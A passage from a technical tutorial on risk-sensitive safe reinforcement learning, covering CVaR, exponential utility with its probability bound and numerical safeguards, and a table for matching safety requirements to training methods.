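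All these methods maximize the CVaR of the return. To enforce a safety budget, the designer would have to apply them to the cost and add a multiplier. Tests of WCSAC showed that a quantile critic can keep the CVaR of the cost within budget where a Gaussian critic fails, but sometimes with a much lower return.

### Exponential utility

Exponential utility, also called the entropic risk measure, gives extra weight to high costs by averaging e^(βX) instead of X:

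ρ = (1/β) log E[e^(βX)], with β > 0.

For small β, ρ is approximately μ + (β/2)σ², the mean plus a variance penalty. For returns, β is negative, so the variance lowers the score. The approximation fails when β is large compared with the scale of the costs, as the values for Route B show.

| β | Exact ρ | μ + (β/2)σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| 0.1 | 77.0 | 55 |
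| 1 | 97.7 | 460 |

The exact score never exceeds the highest possible cost, and a policy that lowers some costs and raises none never gets a worse score. The score also avoids the time inconsistency of variance. Without discounting, the accumulated cost multiplies every possible future value of e^(βX) by the same factor, so it doesn't change which action is best. A learner can therefore use dynamic programming without including the accumulated cost in the state.

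Exponential utility can also guarantee a probability. If an episode goes over budget, e^(βX) exceeds e^(βd), and the average of e^(βX) is e^(βρ). The probability of going over budget is therefore at most e^(−β(d − ρ)), and the constraint

ρ + log(1/ε)/β ≤ d

keeps it below ε. For a 95% requirement at β = 0.6, the added margin is 5.0. Route A scores just under 25 and passes, while Route B scores 101. Unlike Cantelli's margin, this one does not shrink to zero when the cost is constant.

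The effect of rare events is even harder to estimate than with variance. At β = 0.6, each forklift episode contributes e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, to the average, while a batch without forklifts gives a score of 0. If the cost has no upper limit, the true average may be infinite. As with a variance weight, the designer must change β whenever the units of cost change.

#### Keeping the numbers manageable

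The exponential also causes trouble for the computer. At β = 1, a return of 500 becomes about 10²¹⁷, far too large for the number format that neural networks normally use. At β = −1, it rounds to zero. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, address this by having the critic output the logarithm x of the exponential value. With y for the logarithm of the training target, the gradient of the squared error contains the factor

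eˣ(eˣ − eʸ),

which they rewrite as e^(x + max(x, y)) times a number between −1 and 1. Only the first part can grow out of control, so they divide it by a common scale for the batch and clip it.

Granados and Pacheco tried β = −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1 in CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. A critic that learned the exponential values directly led to an optimal policy at only one of these settings, while the new version did so at all four. CartPole has no random transitions, so this experiment tests numerical stability, not caution. They also report that their full algorithm reliably learned to avoid risk in harder simulated robot tasks.

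When the method is adapted to safety with a negative β, the worst returns have the largest exponential values, so clipping could reduce the influence of the episodes the designer cares about most. The critic's target, as printed, also takes the maximum exponential value over the next actions, but for negative β the best action is the one with the smallest value.

### Choosing a requirement

A mean-plus-standard-deviation objective still has a practical advantage when violations are rare. If no episode in a batch goes over budget, the direct probability gradient provides no learning signal, but the mean and standard deviation can still be used to identify actions that make costs higher or more variable. This helps when ordinary episodes give some warning of bad ones, as when a robot's energy use gradually approaches its battery limit. It doesn't help with hazards, such as forklifts, that never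 appear in the data.

Cantelli's form is also sensible when a policy can keep its typical cost well below the budget without losing much return. A deviation penalty, the Gini deviation or exponential utility may all be suitable if the aim is to make returns steadier and no probability needs to be bounded.

More than one row of the table may apply to a task. If the rows conflict, the designer should choose what to test based on the kind of requirement, and can use the other rows to help choose a training method.

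| Question | Situation | Suitable choice | Main condition or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the requirement? | A stated share of episodes within budget | Direct probability constraint | Training data must include both safe and unsafe episodes |
| | The same, with ample room below the budget | **Mean plus deviation, Cantelli's k** | Accurate mean and variance |
| | A limit on the average cost of the worst episodes | CVaR from samples or quantiles | Enough data on bad episodes |
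| | Several limits that must all hold | Constraint tightening | Repeated training and simulation |
| | Steadier returns, with no stated probability | **Mean minus deviation**, or exponential utility | A weight chosen by trial |
| What shape is the cost distribution? | Rare, severe costs | CVaR from quantiles, or a direct probability constraint | The data must include the rare events |
| | Close to Gaussian, including the tail | **Mean plus deviation, Gaussian k** | Evidence about the tail |
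| | Unknown, with finite variance | **Mean plus deviation, Cantelli's k** | May reject good policies |
| What data are available? | Many episodes, some of them unsafe | Direct probability constraint | Noisy gradients |
| | Many episodes, almost none unsafe | **Mean plus deviation** as a training signal | A separate test of the violation rate |
| | A few dozen real trials | Gaussian-process safety probability | Few state variables and smooth dynamics |
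| Is there a model? | A reliable simulator | Constraint tightening | The simulator must include realistic disturbances |
| | A known linear model with convex limits | **Mean minus variance**, solved exactly | No direct guarantee of a probability |
| | No model | Direct probability, CVaR or **mean plus deviation** | Many episodes in the real environment |
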